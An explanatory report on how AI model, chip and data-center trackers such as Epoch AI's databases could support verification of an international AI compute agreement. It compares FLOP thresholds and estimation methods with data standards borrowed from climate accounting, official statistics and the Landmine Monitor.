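# Public and commercial trackers of AI compute and models as sources for an international AI agreement

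## What an AI agreement would need to count, and who counts it now

AI trackers are datasets of AI models, chips, data centers or capabilities that organizations outside government maintain. Research nonprofits publish some for free, and market research firms sell others to investors and chip companies. Companies often don't disclose how much computing went into a model or how many AI chips they own, so much of what the public knows about these figures comes from trackers.

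The trackers matter to diplomacy because several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements that would limit AI development, and the limits in those drafts are numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), for example, contains treaty articles with thresholds and definitions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Under such an agreement, each party would make declarations, meaning official reports about its own chips, sites or training runs. The organisation that administers the agreement, called a treaty body, would then have to decide whether to believe them. Apart from what intelligence agencies hold, the trackers are most of what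 anyone could check a declaration against today.

### The quantities and their units

The drafts and laws deal with the compute used to train a model, the chips a party holds, the size of a computing site and, more loosely, what a model can do.

A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train it, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros). Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Its 90% interval, the range that should contain the true value nine times in ten, is fourfold to sixfold.

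AI chips are processors built for this kind of arithmetic. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison, and Scher and colleagues put the price of sixteen of them at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which is easy to confuse with the size of a training run, measured in FLOP. At its peak an H100 performs 1.979×10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, a format that trades precision for speed. An H100 running at that peak without a break would need about 8,000 years to perform as many operations as Grok 4's training took.

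Companies use many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). The conversion divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by 1.979×10^15. The largest data center known to Epoch AI, the New Carlisle site that Amazon and Anthropic share, has roughly 700,000 H100e.

Scher and colleagues instead base the unit on 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 reaches 989 trillion operations per second, or on speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. The 8-bit and 16-bit definitions give the same count for the H100 and for any other chip that doubles its speed when it drops from 16 bits to 8. But a chip that runs both formats at the same speed counts for half as much under the 8-bit definition as under the 16-bit one. Two parties could therefore honestly declare totals for the same chips that differ by a factor of two.

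The installed base is the stock of AI chips in use at a given date, as distinct from the chips sold in a quarter or a year. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held around 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An agreement to prevent secret training needs a count of the installed base more than it needs sales figures. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so it does not help much if new, monitored chips soon outnumber the old ones.

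IT power is the electrical power available to the computers in a data center, excluding cooling and other overhead. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. If that figure covers the whole site and overhead adds a tenth to what the computers draw, its IT power is about 1 gigawatt, or about 1,400 watts for each H100e. Analysts can use such ratios to roughly estimate the number of chips from a power figure, and an agreement that counts sites by their electricity would depend on them.

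### Thresholds in the drafts and in law

Scher and colleagues set their main limit, the Strict Threshold, at 10^24 FLOP, above which no party could train a model. Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and runs below 10^22 FLOP would be unrestricted. Post-training, which is further training to improve an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. The same limit would apply to any further training of a model that predates the agreement.

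These limits are low. The paper notes that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4×10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's openly released gpt-oss-120B about 5×10^24, so both would have been illegal. Grok 4 exceeds the limit by a factor of 500. The limits are deliberately low because, according to the paper, nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous, and setting them too high would do far more harm than setting them too low.

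The draft also limits hardware. Any group of chips above 16 H100e, or with more total memory than 16 H100s, would have to be in a monitored facility. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in the same building would exceed that limit. At full 16-bit speed, 16 H100s would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, or about one year with 8-bit arithmetic, and real training runs slower than the peak. An owner who stays below the hardware limit would therefore find it hard to break the training limit in a useful amount of time. New Carlisle could in theory reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve minutes. A chip count would do little to show whether a site like that was complying, so inspectors would have to know what the chips were doing.

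Other proposals also use a compute threshold but differ in how it would work. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), Miotti and Wasil drafted a worldwide moratorium that borrows principles from the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties. The treaty's parties would meet at least once a year in Geneva to review the threshold, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals that ends with its own treaty design. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could work in two ways. Governments could restrict who gets the chips, through licences and export controls, or they could regulate the hardware so that large clusters run only with authorisation. Restricting access would require figures on chip sales and ownership, while regulating the hardware would require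 figures on individual clusters.

The European Union's AI Act already uses a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that pose "systemic risks", according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Exceeding the threshold subjects a model to regulation but does not make it illegal. The threshold is ten times the level at which MIRI proposes a ban, and Grok 4 was trained with fifty times as much compute as the EU threshold.

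Any fixed compute threshold goes out of date for two reasons. The first is that more and more models cross it. The first model that Epoch AI put above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch's median projection is around 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, with scenarios for 2027 ranging from about 10 to about 80. A regulator who wants a short list would therefore raise the threshold. The second reason is that better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which would lead a regulator worried about capability to lower the threshold. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the operations needed for a given level of capability fall threefold each year, so something that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take about a ninth of that in two years. Either way, the treaty body needs new figures every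 year. Under the draft, the head of its technical body could change the FLOP limits immediately in an emergency, for thirty days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree.

An agreement would also need to define what counts as one model. Epoch AI treats DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 as a single model in its projection, because DeepSeek made R1 by post-training V3. Under the MIRI draft, the post-training of R1 would be a separate run with its own ceiling. A count that merges the two works well for studying trends but would miss a violation of that ceiling.

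Capability is the hardest of the quantities to put into a treaty. Scher and colleagues define artificial superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. No test score can establish that, and they propose limiting training instead. Their paper does include a chart of existing models that gives each one's score on a commercial capability index next to its training compute. That seems about the right role for such scores in this draft, as evidence of whether a FLOP threshold still corresponds to the intended level of capability.

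### Who counts these things today

Epoch AI publishes the widest set of free data, under a licence (CC BY 4.0) that lets anyone copy and republish it with credit. The other free sources mostly measure capability. The nonprofit METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete, and the ARC Prize Foundation, also a nonprofit, scores models on puzzles that people find easy. Two companies, Artificial Analysis and LMArena, publish rankings. Estimates of chips and servers come largely from firms that sell their data: the semiconductor specialists SemiAnalysis and TechInsights, and the market research firms Omdia, IDC and TrendForce.

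| Tracker | Type of body | What it counts | Free access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, AI Models | Nonprofit | Training compute, size, cost and hardware of over 3,200 systems since 1950 | Yes |
| Epoch AI, AI Chip Sales | Nonprofit | Chips shipped and revenue, by vendor | Yes |
| Epoch AI, AI Chip Owners | Nonprofit | Share of world AI chip capacity held by major companies | Yes |
| Epoch AI, AI Chip Users | Nonprofit | Computing used by five leading developers, in H100e with 90% intervals | Yes |
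| Epoch AI, AI Data Centers | Nonprofit | Location, power capacity and construction dates of sites | Yes |
| Epoch AI, GPU Clusters | Nonprofit | Over 500 large computing clusters | Yes |
| Epoch AI, Capabilities Index | Nonprofit | One score per model, combined from many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR | Nonprofit | Length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time | Yes |
| ARC Prize | Nonprofit | Scores on the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks | Yes |
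| Artificial Analysis | Company | Capability index, speed and price of models | Rankings free, some reports paid |
| LMArena | Company | Rankings from users' votes between pairs of answers | Rankings free |
| SemiAnalysis | Company | Chip shipments and data center capacity | Mostly paid, some articles free |
| TechInsights | Company | Chip designs, from dismantled products, and chip markets | Mostly paid |
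| Omdia | Company | Servers and AI chips, by vendor and buyer | Mostly paid |
| IDC | Company | Server shipments and spending on AI infrastructure | Mostly paid, press summaries free |
| TrendForce | Company | AI server and memory chip shipments | Mostly paid, press summaries free |

All the free, downloadable data on chips and sites in this list come from one organisation. A treaty body that wanted another organisation's estimate of how many chips are installed would have to buy it.

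Epoch AI keeps owners and users of chips in separate datasets because AI developers rent much of their computing from cloud companies. A limit on the chips that a party *holds* is different from a limit on the chips that it can *use*, since a government could comply with the first while its companies rented chips abroad.

The lists also cover far fewer clusters than the strictest proposal would require. Five hundred large clusters may fairly represent the industry's big machines, but the MIRI draft would require monitoring every cluster that costs much more than half a million dollars, and plenty of university departments and mid-sized firms have one. No public tracker attempts this, and Scher and colleagues do not expect one to. They would have intelligence and law-enforcement agencies find the existing chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reports, power monitoring, inspections and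 whistleblowers, with open sources as one input among several.

### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

No binding agreement between the United States and China limits AI development. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, binds the states that ratify it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not limit computing.

Washington and Beijing have committed to talk about AI and to warn each other about incidents, neither of which requires anyone to count chips or FLOP. At the end of President Xi Jinping's visit in September, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for warnings about incidents. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the name does not imply talks about superintelligence in MIRI's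 sense. China's State Council confirmed the same two points under the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts.

There has been little follow-up. Before President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would advance the dialogue there, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. The day after the meeting, Bessent told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes that agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump said he and Xi would also create some joint safety mechanisms but gave no details, according to TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI*. It is unclear from public reports whether officials also held the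 formal session due by November. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) had found no public information on who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

Limits on computing look remote. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as VOA reported. On 16 November his Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese entities rent in data centers abroad, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship can bear. It also reports that Paul Triolo, a consultant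 on Chinese technology policy, expects that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. If Triolo is right, the first threshold the two countries negotiate will concern incidents, about which the trackers in the table contain little information.

The United States also has a voluntary domestic accord between the White House and six companies. On 3 December the signatories agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

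## What a treaty body should require before it cites an outside dataset

No treaty body for AI exists yet, so none has had to decide which trackers it may cite. Other international bodies have dealt with outside data for decades. Statistical agencies draw on sources they do not control, climate negotiators accept submissions from campaign groups, and the states that banned landmines get a yearly report on their compliance from the campaigners who pushed for the ban. Their rules and habits suggest seven tests for an outside dataset:

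1. It measures the quantity that the treaty limits.
2. Its authors publish their method and sources.
3. An outsider can rebuild a figure from those sources.
4. Each version stays fixed, and a log records what changed between versions.
5. The authors have measured their error against reference values, meaning figures from the company concerned or from another direct source.
6. It covers all the parties equally well.
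7. The authors declare their interests, and those interests do not decide the results.

None of the sources for this list contains all seven requirements. The UN General Assembly's *Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics* (2014) sets out ten rules for government statistical agencies, which the UN Statistical Commission first adopted in 1994. Climate accounting has more detailed rules, and its figures resemble those of the AI trackers. A country's emissions total is mostly an estimate. *Introduction to the 2006 Guidelines* (2006), by Rypdal, Paciornik and colleagues, explains that compilers multiply an activity, such as the amount of fuel burned, by the emissions per unit of that activity. An analyst who multiplies a data center's power by a typical number of chips per megawatt uses much the same method. The guidelines of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN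 body that assesses climate research, set five criteria for judging an emissions inventory: transparency, completeness, consistency, comparability and accuracy.

### The right quantity, by a method others can follow

The first UN principle requires official statistics to meet "the test of practical utility". Similarly, under the GHG Protocol, a set of standards for greenhouse gas accounting, companies should provide data that serve their users' decisions. (*Data quality principles from major GHG accounting protocols, standards, and guidelines* (2022), a compilation by the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, includes the wording of this and several other standards.) Useful data for an AI agreement would measure what the treaty measures, in the same units. A good estimate of the chips that a country's companies own does not show how many chips are on its territory, and a count in 8-bit H100e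 does not fit a treaty that uses the 16-bit definition.

Drafters can also choose what to limit based on the data available. The IPCC guidelines assign emissions from road fuel to the country where the driver buys it, even if the driver then crosses a border, because sales statistics are widely available and usually much more accurate. An AI agreement could likewise limit something outsiders can count, even if it only roughly tracks what the drafters care about.

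The third UN principle obliges statistical agencies to present their sources, methods and procedures. Similarly, the IPCC's transparency criterion says outsiders should be able to understand how an inventory was compiled. A protocol for city emissions in the GHGMI compilation is stricter and says outsiders with the same source data should be able to derive the same results. These are separate tests because a market research firm could describe its method in full but withhold the underlying sales data, leaving readers unable to check its number.

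Some secrecy is legitimate. The sixth UN principle requires agencies to keep data on individual companies strictly confidential and use them only for statistics, so a statistics office could not hand over records of one company's chip purchases as evidence against its government. A treaty body could let a few reviewers rebuild a figure from confidential data, on terms similar to those in the IPCC's rules of procedure (2018). Under those rules, an author who relies on a source that is neither public nor on sale must send the IPCC a copy. Reviewers can see it on request, and the secretariat keeps it after publication in case someone later alleges an error.

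The same procedure covers literature that is not peer reviewed. The panel agreed at a session in Kampala in November 2011 to handle such literature more strictly, according to IISD, a think tank on sustainable development. The panel's authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments, companies and research institutions if they check the quality of each source themselves. Newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and blogs and social media are never acceptable. A treaty body for AI should probably not copy that last rule, because AI researchers publish much careful work as posts on their own websites. Under the seven tests, a treaty body would judge a dataset by what its authors disclose, wherever they publish it.

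### Versions and errors

The GHG Protocol calls for companies to document any change to their data, their methods or the boundary of what they count. This matters because, under the IPCC's consistency criterion, a difference between two years should reflect a real difference in emissions. If a tracker changes its method in 2027 and its figure for China rises by a third, a reader needs to know how much of the rise comes from new chips.

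A treaty body should also keep its own snapshot of everything it cites, because a vendor can revise a subscription database at any time, and a customer who looks up the same entry a year later may find a different number. The IPCC stores copies only of sources that people cannot obtain or buy, which works for printed reports but not for databases that change.

A tracker's change log should distinguish errors from other revisions, as the IPCC's 2011 error procedure does. The procedure covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, and excludes new knowledge and differences of opinion. Anyone can report an alleged error to the secretariat. If the authors agree that they made one, they write a correction, and the IPCC posts it online. If they disagree, the case goes to a small review group and then, if necessary, to at least three experts who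 had no part in the chapter. If that fails, the IPCC posts a signed "Contested Erratum", which describes the alleged error and explains that the matter remains unresolved until the next assessment. For a treaty body, a revision that corrects a miscount is more worrying than one that reflects a company's newly published figures, so the log should record the reason for each revision as well as the new number.

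A treaty body should insist that a tracker's past estimates be scored against reference values, although this test of measured error has the weakest precedent. Under the IPCC's accuracy criterion, inventories should be neither too high nor too low "so far as can be judged", and under its guidelines compilers should estimate the range and likelihood of possible values. The IPCC's *Quality Assurance/Quality Control and Verification*, a chapter of the same guidelines, treats verification as part of good practice. But the criteria do not require anyone to collect past estimates and score them. The scoring is needed because a 90% interval often rests on its authors' judgement, and only a comparison with reference values shows how good that judgement is. If twenty companies later disclose their true figures, about eighteen should fall inside a tracker's 90% intervals. If only twelve do, the intervals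 are too narrow, and readers should treat them as wider than stated. The comparison also shows whether the misses lie mostly on one side, which would suggest a bias that the treaty body could correct for.

### Coverage and interests

Covering countries evenly corresponds to two of the IPCC's criteria for climate inventories, comparability and completeness. Readers should be able to compare one country's inventory with another's, and compilers should document what is missing and justify leaving it out. A climate inventory can meet both criteria because every country follows the same guidelines and has access to its own records, whereas the compilers of an AI tracker can use only what each country lets outsiders see.

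Suppose two parties each hold 100,000 H100e. A tracker finds 90% of the chips in the first country, where companies publish detailed accounts, and half of those in the second. It would report 90,000 and 50,000. The more open country would appear to have the larger stock, which would give it a reason to disclose less in future. Using a different tracker for each country does not solve the problem. A GHG Protocol standard in the GHGMI compilation warns against comparing results from different organisations, since differences in method can look like real differences.

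On interests, the second UN principle requires agencies to choose their methods on strictly professional grounds. The IPCC requires the published proceedings of its workshops to acknowledge all sources of funding. Disclosure is easier to check than influence. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether a funder's interests affected a result, and a published method and a score against reference values probably reveal more about this than a list of donors does. An organisation can have a strong interest and still produce usable data, as the campaign against landmines has done for more than 25 years.

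### Landmine Monitor

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty forbids its parties to use, produce, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines. Each party must destroy its stockpile within four years, clear its mined areas within ten, and report on its own progress. In June 1998 the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a network of groups, began a project to check whether the parties were complying. The project now also covers the treaty on cluster munitions. *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) is the 27th edition of its annual report.

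A dozen researchers and editors wrote that edition, in separate teams for ban policy, the impact of mines, and funding. More than a dozen other researchers contributed material on over 30 countries. They work mainly from public information, with occasional field missions, and do not report from war zones. A committee of five nongovernmental organisations reviews the text with the team leaders and ICBL staff. The reviewers are not fully separate from the writers, because the committee member from Human Rights Watch also belongs to the ban policy team. The IPCC is stricter and does not let review editors review chapters they wrote.

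Most of the named funders are governments that the Monitor reports on. Australia, Austria, Canada, France, Germany, Luxembourg, Norway, Switzerland and the Holy See belong to the treaty and helped pay for the 2025 edition. The United States, which does not belong to the treaty, also contributed. It earmarked its money for research on subjects such as contamination, casualties and clearance, but not for ban policy, the section on the use, production and stockpiling of mines. The Monitor names these governments but not its private donors, and it lists no amounts. An AI tracker with similar funding would satisfy only part of the test on interests.

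The ICBL continuously updates and corrects the Monitor, and invites corrections from governments and anyone else. The preface describes no procedure for an entry that a government continues to dispute, so the Monitor has no equivalent of the IPCC's contested erratum. It does separate confirmed findings from unconfirmed reports. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2021* (2021) identified new mine use by armed groups in six countries, and listed seven more where it had received reports but lacked the information or independent verification to decide. In June 2026 the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2026) published casualty data for the previous year as a preliminary "barometer" while research was still under way.

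The ICBL calls the Monitor the "de facto monitoring regime" for the treaty, but also "not a technical verification system or a formal inspection regime". The first description is the ICBL's own, but governments give it some support by supplying the researchers with information and money. The 2024 edition came out before the treaty's Fifth Review Conference, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor (2024), so delegates had an outside account of compliance. The ICBL's *Landmine Monitor 2023* (2023) assessed progress against the action plan that the parties had adopted in 2019, which makes its findings harder to dismiss as advocacy.

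States also confront each other with outside reports of this kind. The 2021 edition quotes Bangladesh complaining that Myanmar's only answer to a "fact-based report" of mine-laying on their border was outright denial. Bangladesh could use the report, whoever wrote it, to press for an answer, but Myanmar, which has not joined the treaty, could refuse to give one. Published reports influence only governments that care about publicity. The 2025 edition has sections on states that are withdrawing from the treaty and on Ukraine's declaration that it was suspending the treaty.

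### Background, questions and findings

In Katowice in December 2018, the parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change adopted rules on the use of outside data (UNFCCC, 2018). The global stocktake, a periodic review of progress towards the agreement's goals, can draw on submissions from "non-Party stakeholders", such as campaign groups and companies, as well as reports from governments and the IPCC. But the stocktake considers information "at a collective level", and its outputs are to "have no individual Party focus", so it can use a campaign group's figures to help show that the world is behind on its goals, but not to single out a country.

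A separate committee of twelve experts deals with individual countries. It cannot impose penalties, yet its sources are narrower and its procedures are cautious. It may seek expert advice and obtain information from bodies and processes under or serving the agreement, but the rules do not list submissions from outside groups. An outside dataset could perhaps reach the committee through an expert it consults, but not directly. The committee can open a case when a country fails to file a required report, though it may not then judge the content of such reports. If a report has significant and persistent inconsistencies, the committee needs the country's consent to take them up, and it works from the official expert review. The country receives the draft findings, and the committee has to take its comments into account.

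Between the stocktake and the committee there is room for what the Monitor does in practice, which is to give governments grounds for asking each other questions. An AI treaty body could therefore use an outside dataset in three ways: as background on trends, as a reason to ask a party a question, or as support for a finding against a party. A GHG Protocol standard in the GHGMI compilation states the principle that separates them, which is that the acceptable level of uncertainty depends on the intended use. The seven tests become stricter in the same way:

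| Test | Background on trends | Question to a party | Finding against a party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right quantity | A related quantity is enough | Analysts can convert it to the treaty's unit | The treaty's own quantity and unit |
| Published method | An outline | Full description | Full description, with every assumption |
| Outsider can rebuild a figure | Desirable | The treaty body's staff can | The accused party and an independent reviewer can |
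| Fixed versions | Dated snapshot and change log | The party receives the snapshot | The treaty body also stores the underlying sources |
| Measured error | May be large if it is steady | Roughly known | Small enough to rule out compliance |
| Even coverage | Authors state the gaps | The treaty body looks equally hard at every party | The same standard of proof for every party |
| Interests | Declared | Declared | Declared, with confirmation from a source that does not share them |

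Before it asks a question or makes a finding based on a tracker's figure, the treaty body should also show the tracker's staff how it intends to use that figure. The fourth of the UN Fundamental Principles of Official Statistics entitles statistical agencies to comment on misuse of their statistics, and the people who made an estimate often know best which conclusions it cannot support.

An invented example shows how much the intended use of a dataset matters. Suppose an agreement caps each party at 100,000 H100e, and one party declares 90,000. A tracker's central estimate is 120,000, with a 90% interval from 80,000 to 180,000, a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Two years earlier, its estimate for the same party was 30,000, with the same factor of error.

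The estimate is good enough to use as background. The party's stock appears to have quadrupled in two years. If the tracker makes the same proportional error every year, for example by assuming too much power per chip, the error cancels out and the true growth is also fourfold. If the two years' errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval for growth runs from a little over twofold to about sevenfold. The stock is growing fast in either case, and the treaty body can plan for that.

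The estimate is also a good reason to ask the party for an explanation. Under the same assumption about errors, and ignoring the party's declaration, there is about a 77% chance that the party is over the cap. The party may have a good answer, such as a shipment that it resold abroad. If the tracker is wrong, asking leads to some correspondence and perhaps some irritation.

The estimate is too uncertain to support a finding, because the interval includes the 90,000 that the party declared and there is a 23% chance that the party is within the cap. The problem gets worse when the treaty body checks many parties. If twenty parties each held exactly 90,000 and declared it honestly, a tracker with this margin of error would put about seven of them above the cap by chance. False findings against those seven would probably end the agreement, although unnecessary letters to them would only be a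 nuisance.

The whole interval would lie above the cap only if the central estimate exceeded 150,000, or if the margin of error around 120,000 shrank from a factor of 1.5 to less than 1.2. Climate accountants apply a related rule to projects that claim to have cut emissions. When the uncertainty is high, they choose values more likely to understate the cut than to overstate it. In a finding against a party, the claim is that the party exceeded the cap, so the treaty body should use the low end of the interval, which here is 80,000 and well within the cap.

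## Estimates of the computing used to train AI models

Epoch AI's model database is the main public source for training compute, which the MIRI draft would limit and the EU's AI Act uses to identify models with systemic risks. The database lists 3,731 models and gives training compute for 1,429 of them, or 38%, according to *Records*, the part of Epoch AI's documentation that defines each column. Some figures come directly from developers. Epoch AI's staff calculate others from a model's size and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. When they have none of this information, they sometimes infer the figure from test scores.

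### Which models get in

Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets a low bar for adding a model to the database. There must be reliable evidence that the model exists and matters to machine learning, it must have a component that learns, and somebody must have trained it. Staff then mark about 30% of the models as notable. A model qualifies with over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, a state-of-the-art result, historical importance or a high training cost (at least $1 million and at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far). The database's FAQ gives the citation threshold as 1,000 instead. Epoch AI runs an automated web search for new models every week. Prominent releases usually appear within days, but obscure ones can take months.

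If a developer releases several versions of a model, the staff prefer to list the one that took the most compute, which suits an agreement about large training runs. The requirement for public evidence is less suitable, because it excludes any model that its developer never reveals. Epoch AI thinks the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. That is reasonable while companies train models to sell them, but a government breaking an agreement would have good reason to hide its largest model.

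### Counting the operations

If a developer publishes the total computing used to train a model, the staff enter that figure. Otherwise they prefer to count the training operations, because calculating the total from the chips used usually requires guessing how efficiently the chips ran.

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters and takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

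training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the developer runs through the data more than once, the result is multiplied by the number of passes.

Many recent models are a "mixture of experts", a set of smaller networks of which only a few process each token. Only the active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek (2024) reported that its V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3×10^24 FLOP. An analyst who knew only the total size would get 6.0×10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and would wrongly place V3 above the EU threshold of 10^25.

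DeepSeek later published a figure that can be used to check this result. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that training took about 250 billion operations per token. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 3.7×10^24 FLOP, 13% above the formula's estimate. An error of that size would rarely matter to a treaty body. It probably comes mostly from attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others, because the formula leaves out the part of attention's computing that grows with the length of the text.

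### Chips, time and utilisation

The other main formula starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Delays in memory and networks keep it well below 100%, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs.

DeepSeek reported that V3's main training phase took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and slower connections between chips, according to *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026). At the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chips could have performed 9.5×10^24 operations in that time. Utilisation of 30–50% gives 2.8×10^24 to 4.7×10^24 FLOP. The operation count of 3.3×10^24 is within that range and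 implies a utilisation of about 35%.

The agreement between the hardware estimate and the operation count depends on choices that an analyst could easily have made differently. DeepSeek did part of the training in 8-bit arithmetic, for which an H100's peak is twice as high as in 16-bit. An analyst who used the 8-bit peak with the usual utilisation would get 5.7×10^24 to 9.5×10^24 FLOP, about two to three times the operation count. Denain and Wu assume that H800s achieve only 15–35% of their peak because of their slower memory and connections. With the 16-bit peak, that gives 1.4×10^24 to 3.3×10^24 FLOP, and the operation count is at the very top of this range. Even for a run this well documented, reasonable assumptions about the hardware give estimates from 1.4×10^24 to 9.5×10^24 FLOP, all below the EU threshold and above MIRI's Strict Threshold of 10^24.

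The two formulas also agree closely for Llama 2 70B, a model that Meta released in 2023. Meta reported about 1.72 million chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. From this, Epoch AI gets 7.7×10^23 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Counting operations gives 8.4×10^23 FLOP, 9% more.

Developers seldom publish enough for this kind of comparison. The database has the parameter count for 64% of models, the type of chip for 32%, the number of chips for 23% and the training time for 15%. It has utilisation for 63 of 3,731 models.

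Analysts had to rely on a leak to estimate the computing used to train GPT-4. SemiAnalysis examined leaked data which suggest that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. At the A100's peak of 312 trillion operations per second and a utilisation of 30–50%, that is 1.8×10^25 to 3.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP falls within this range, so it is good if the leaked figures are accurate, which only OpenAI can confirm.

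An agreement would also have to settle counting conventions. Epoch AI counts a combined multiplication and addition as two operations, while some sources count it as one, which halves the total. Epoch AI also does not adjust for precision, so an 8-bit operation counts the same as a 16-bit one. If a treaty used the same rule, a developer that switched to 8-bit training could reach the FLOP limit in about half the chip time.

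### Estimates from test scores

When a developer reveals neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch AI sometimes estimates the training compute from the model's scores on many benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability. For each benchmark, analysts fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose training compute is known. They then find the compute at which each curve reaches the score of the model in question, and take the median across benchmarks.

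To test the method, Epoch AI left out models with known compute one at a time and estimated them from the rest. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. Some of the results were:

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Estimate ÷ true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0×10^24 | 4.6×10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0×10^24 | 3.4×10^24 | 1.1 |
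| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9×10^24 | 1.5×10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama-3 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 2.6×10^25 | 0.7 |

The method would have wrongly placed Qwen-2.5 72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, above the EU threshold. It overestimated the compute of all three Chinese models in the table, as one would expect if their developers got more performance out of each operation than the developers of the comparison models did. Three models are too few to establish a bias, but a treaty body should worry about a method that could overstate the compute of whichever party trains its models more efficiently.

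GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, provides a partial test of the method. Epoch AI estimated its training compute at 6.4×10^25 FLOP from test scores. *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying the team had been "aiming for another 10x jump". If he meant ten times GPT-4's compute, the true figure is about 2×10^26 FLOP, roughly three times the estimate. Errors this large are ordinary for this method.

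Compute estimates derived from benchmark scores can't serve as independent evidence about capability. If a treaty body plots test scores against training compute to check whether 10^25 FLOP still corresponds to a certain level of ability, any model whose compute was estimated from its scores will fall near the fitted curve, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Epoch AI tells users to exclude such models from this kind of analysis and has a column that identifies them. Excluding them leaves few closed frontier models, which are the ones the treaty body would most want to plot.

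The method also works worst for the newest models. Because algorithms improve, a new model needs less compute to reach a given score than the older models on the curve did, so the estimate is too high. For that reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Google's Gemini 2.0 Pro. It also excluded "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1, which raise their scores by doing more computing while they answer.

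### What the confidence labels mean at a legal threshold

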